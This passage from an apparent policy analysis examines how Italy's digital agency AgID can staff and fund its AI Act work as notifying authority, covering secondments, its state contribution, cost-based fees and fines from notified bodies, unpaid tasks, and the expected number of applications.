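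AgID may not be recruiting for AI. Its list of priority skills includes digitalisation, simplifying procedures, managing EU structural funds, and inspection and supervision, but not AI expertise. Skills in inspection and supervision would suit a notifying authority.

The special secondment scheme is probably AgID's best way to add staff without breaking the no-new-costs clause. AgID was using 24 of its 40 places, and five of those 24 people are due to move to its permanent roll, so it could borrow about 20 more. Their home administrations would keep paying their basic salaries, and AgID would pay only some of the extras. The scheme therefore requires other administrations to give up employees they still pay, which may be why so many places are empty.

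### The state's contribution

The 2026 budget law gives AgID €17,514,805 for 2026 and €52 less in each of the next two years. This is the main sum on which AgID can plan, though it can also receive money for specific projects. AgID adopted its own 2026 budget on 16 October 2025, six days after Law 132 entered into force, and the Prime Minister's office approved it in December.

The state's contribution thus stays flat through the years in which the AI work should build up, and inflation will reduce its value. Still, the sums needed are small. AgID puts the basic cost of an official at €38,403 a year, including employer contributions. Ten AI specialists at that grade would cost about €384,000, or 2.2% of the state's contribution, although allowances would add to the cost and good specialists might want more than the entry salary. AgID could perhaps find that much in its budget, but it could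 not hire ten permanent officials with the money because it lacks both the free posts and the hiring budget.

### Fees from notified bodies

The 2026 decree gives AgID new income from fees and fines. The details come from the drafts and may differ in the published text, although Studio Cataldi's summary of the final decree still places AgID's role in Article 13.

Article 13(4) of the Italian government's *Schema di decreto legislativo* requires notified bodies to pay for AgID's checks that they still meet the AI Act's requirements. AgID carries out periodic audits, and extraordinary ones when it suspects a problem. The paragraph refers to Article 30 of Law 234 of 2012, which requires such fees to be public, fixed in advance and based on the actual cost of the service. The money goes through the state budget and back to the administration that did the work.

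The paragraph does not mention assessing new applicants. Article 30 of the 2012 law covers services as well as checks, so AgID might argue that it can charge for applications too. But the drafters cited that law only in a paragraph about monitoring, so an applicant could reasonably refuse to pay.

The June *Relazione tecnica* does not address this gap. It concludes that AgID's powers under Article 13 cost the state nothing because supervised bodies pay for ordinary and extraordinary checks. This accounts for the cost of monitoring, but not of the work that comes before it.

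Fees based on cost will not bring in much. If each notified body takes 40 working days of AgID's time a year, five would take 200 days, a little less than one official's working year. The fees would cover roughly that official's salary and overheads, but AgID would still need to find the official.

### Fines

Under Article 25(2) of the draft, AgID gets back all the fines it imposes. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, sets the ceilings for the two kinds of breach that concern AgID:

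- **Breach of a notified body's duties (Article 99(4)(f)):** €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.
- **Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to an authority's request (Article 99(5)):** €7.5 million or 1% of turnover.

The ceiling is the higher of the two amounts for a large company and the lower for a small or medium-sized one. An Italian certification company may well be small, in which case the lower amount would apply.

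In the usual Italian procedure, a company pays its fine into the state's general revenue. The Economy Ministry then issues a decree that assigns the same amount to a spending line, from which it is transferred to AgID. A fine paid late in the year may not reach AgID until the next year.

### An example from application to fine

An imaginary certification company in Milan has 60 employees and a turnover of €10 million. It wants to assess biometric identification systems and applies to AgID in early 2027.

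| Step | What AgID does | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Checks the file and the company's competence | AgID, under the draft |
| Designation | Has different staff take the decision, then notifies the Commission | AgID, under the draft |
| Periodic audits | Checks that the company still meets the requirements | The company |
| Extraordinary audit | Investigates a suspected problem | The company |
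| Restriction or suspension | Hears the company, decides, and deals with the certificates already issued | Unclear |
| Fine | Runs the procedure and defends it in court if necessary | AgID at first; it may later receive the fine |

The fifth step is unclear because Article 13(4) charges the company for "checks", and a procedure to suspend it is arguably something else.

Suppose AgID designates the company in mid-2027, audits it in 2028 and finds that its assessors have been working for a manufacturer whose systems they certify. Because the company is small, the maximum fine is 3% of its turnover, or €300,000, rather than €15 million. If AgID imposes a third of the maximum, it gets €100,000, enough to pay two or three officials for a year at the basic rate. The money would probably not arrive before 2029, and an appeal could delay it for years or cancel the fine.

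AgID could not prudently hire anyone on the basis of income from fines. A permanent official must be paid every year, while fines depend on somebody breaking the rules and AgID having the staff to find out. If the notified bodies comply, AgID will collect no fines but will still have to supervise them. Making a short-staffed agency partly dependent on the penalties it imposes could also tempt it to fine too readily, though the temptation is probably slight with so few companies to supervise.

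AgID could more safely spend occasional income on equipment, training or short contracts with outside experts. It has plenty of experience with such contracts, and a biometrics expert could be very useful for a single difficult application.

### Work that nobody pays for

Most of AgID's other AI tasks bring in no money. The largest is probably the regulatory sandbox, which small firms generally enter for free. The members of its operating group receive no extra pay.

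The agreements with the market surveillance authorities will also take time. The Governo italiano draft lists five such authorities: ACN, the Bank of Italy, Consob, IVASS and the data protection authority. AgID must inform the coordination committee when it opens negotiations on an agreement and when it signs one.

AgID may also issue guidelines and set up research and training projects with universities. According to the *Relazione tecnica*, it must agree with ACN on how to register AI systems used as safety components in critical infrastructure.

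None of these tasks needs a large team, and AgID can postpone the optional ones. But the same few specialists would probably do most of them, so work on an agreement with Consob would leave them less time for applications. If AgID is short of people, guidelines and research projects will probably fall behind first, because they have no deadlines and no applicants waiting for an answer.

### How much work will arrive, and when

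Unione europea's *Regolamento (UE) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, gives AgID more time. It postpones the obligations for high-risk uses such as biometrics and recruitment from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws from August 2027 to August 2028. The preamble cites delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national conformity assessment systems. Italy was one of the late countries, since its decree entered into force more than two months after the original August 2026 date.

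It is unclear whether any organisation has applied to AgID. The rules on notified bodies have applied since August 2025, but organisations had little reason to hurry until recently. A company that wants to certify biometric systems before December 2027 must be designated some months earlier, so the first large group of applications, if there is one, should come in 2027. Until then AgID's main job is to write its procedures and train the people who will use them.

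AgID may receive few applications from organisations that want to become notified bodies. Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, a body that already certifies medical devices or machinery can also check the AI in them, provided that the authority for its sector has verified that it meets certain additional requirements. Many of the most obvious candidates might therefore never need to apply to AgID. For biometric systems used by the police or the immigration authorities, a market surveillance authority does the job of the notified body.

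The delay in technical standards could increase demand for notified bodies, and with it the number of applicants. A provider of a biometric system can check its own product only if it applies harmonised European standards, or common specifications that the Commission has adopted in their place. If neither is ready in time, the provider must use a notified body. Even so, Italy is more likely to have a handful of applicants than dozens in the first few years, and an office of 10 people could handle that many if somebody there understands AI.

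### Later measures

No measure since Law 132 is known to give AgID extra posts or money for its AI work. The 2027 budget bill, which Parliament must pass by the end of December, could contain one, as could the 2026 decree-laws on the recovery plan and public employment. Those decree-laws could also help indirectly by extending the contracts of AgID's 19 recovery-plan officials.

Along with the 2026 decree, the government announced €100 million to train teachers in AI. The money probably comes from the EU recovery plan. In November 2025, the education ministry had already set aside the same amount from that plan for AI training in schools. The sum is nearly six times what AgID receives from the state in a year, but none of it is for AgID.
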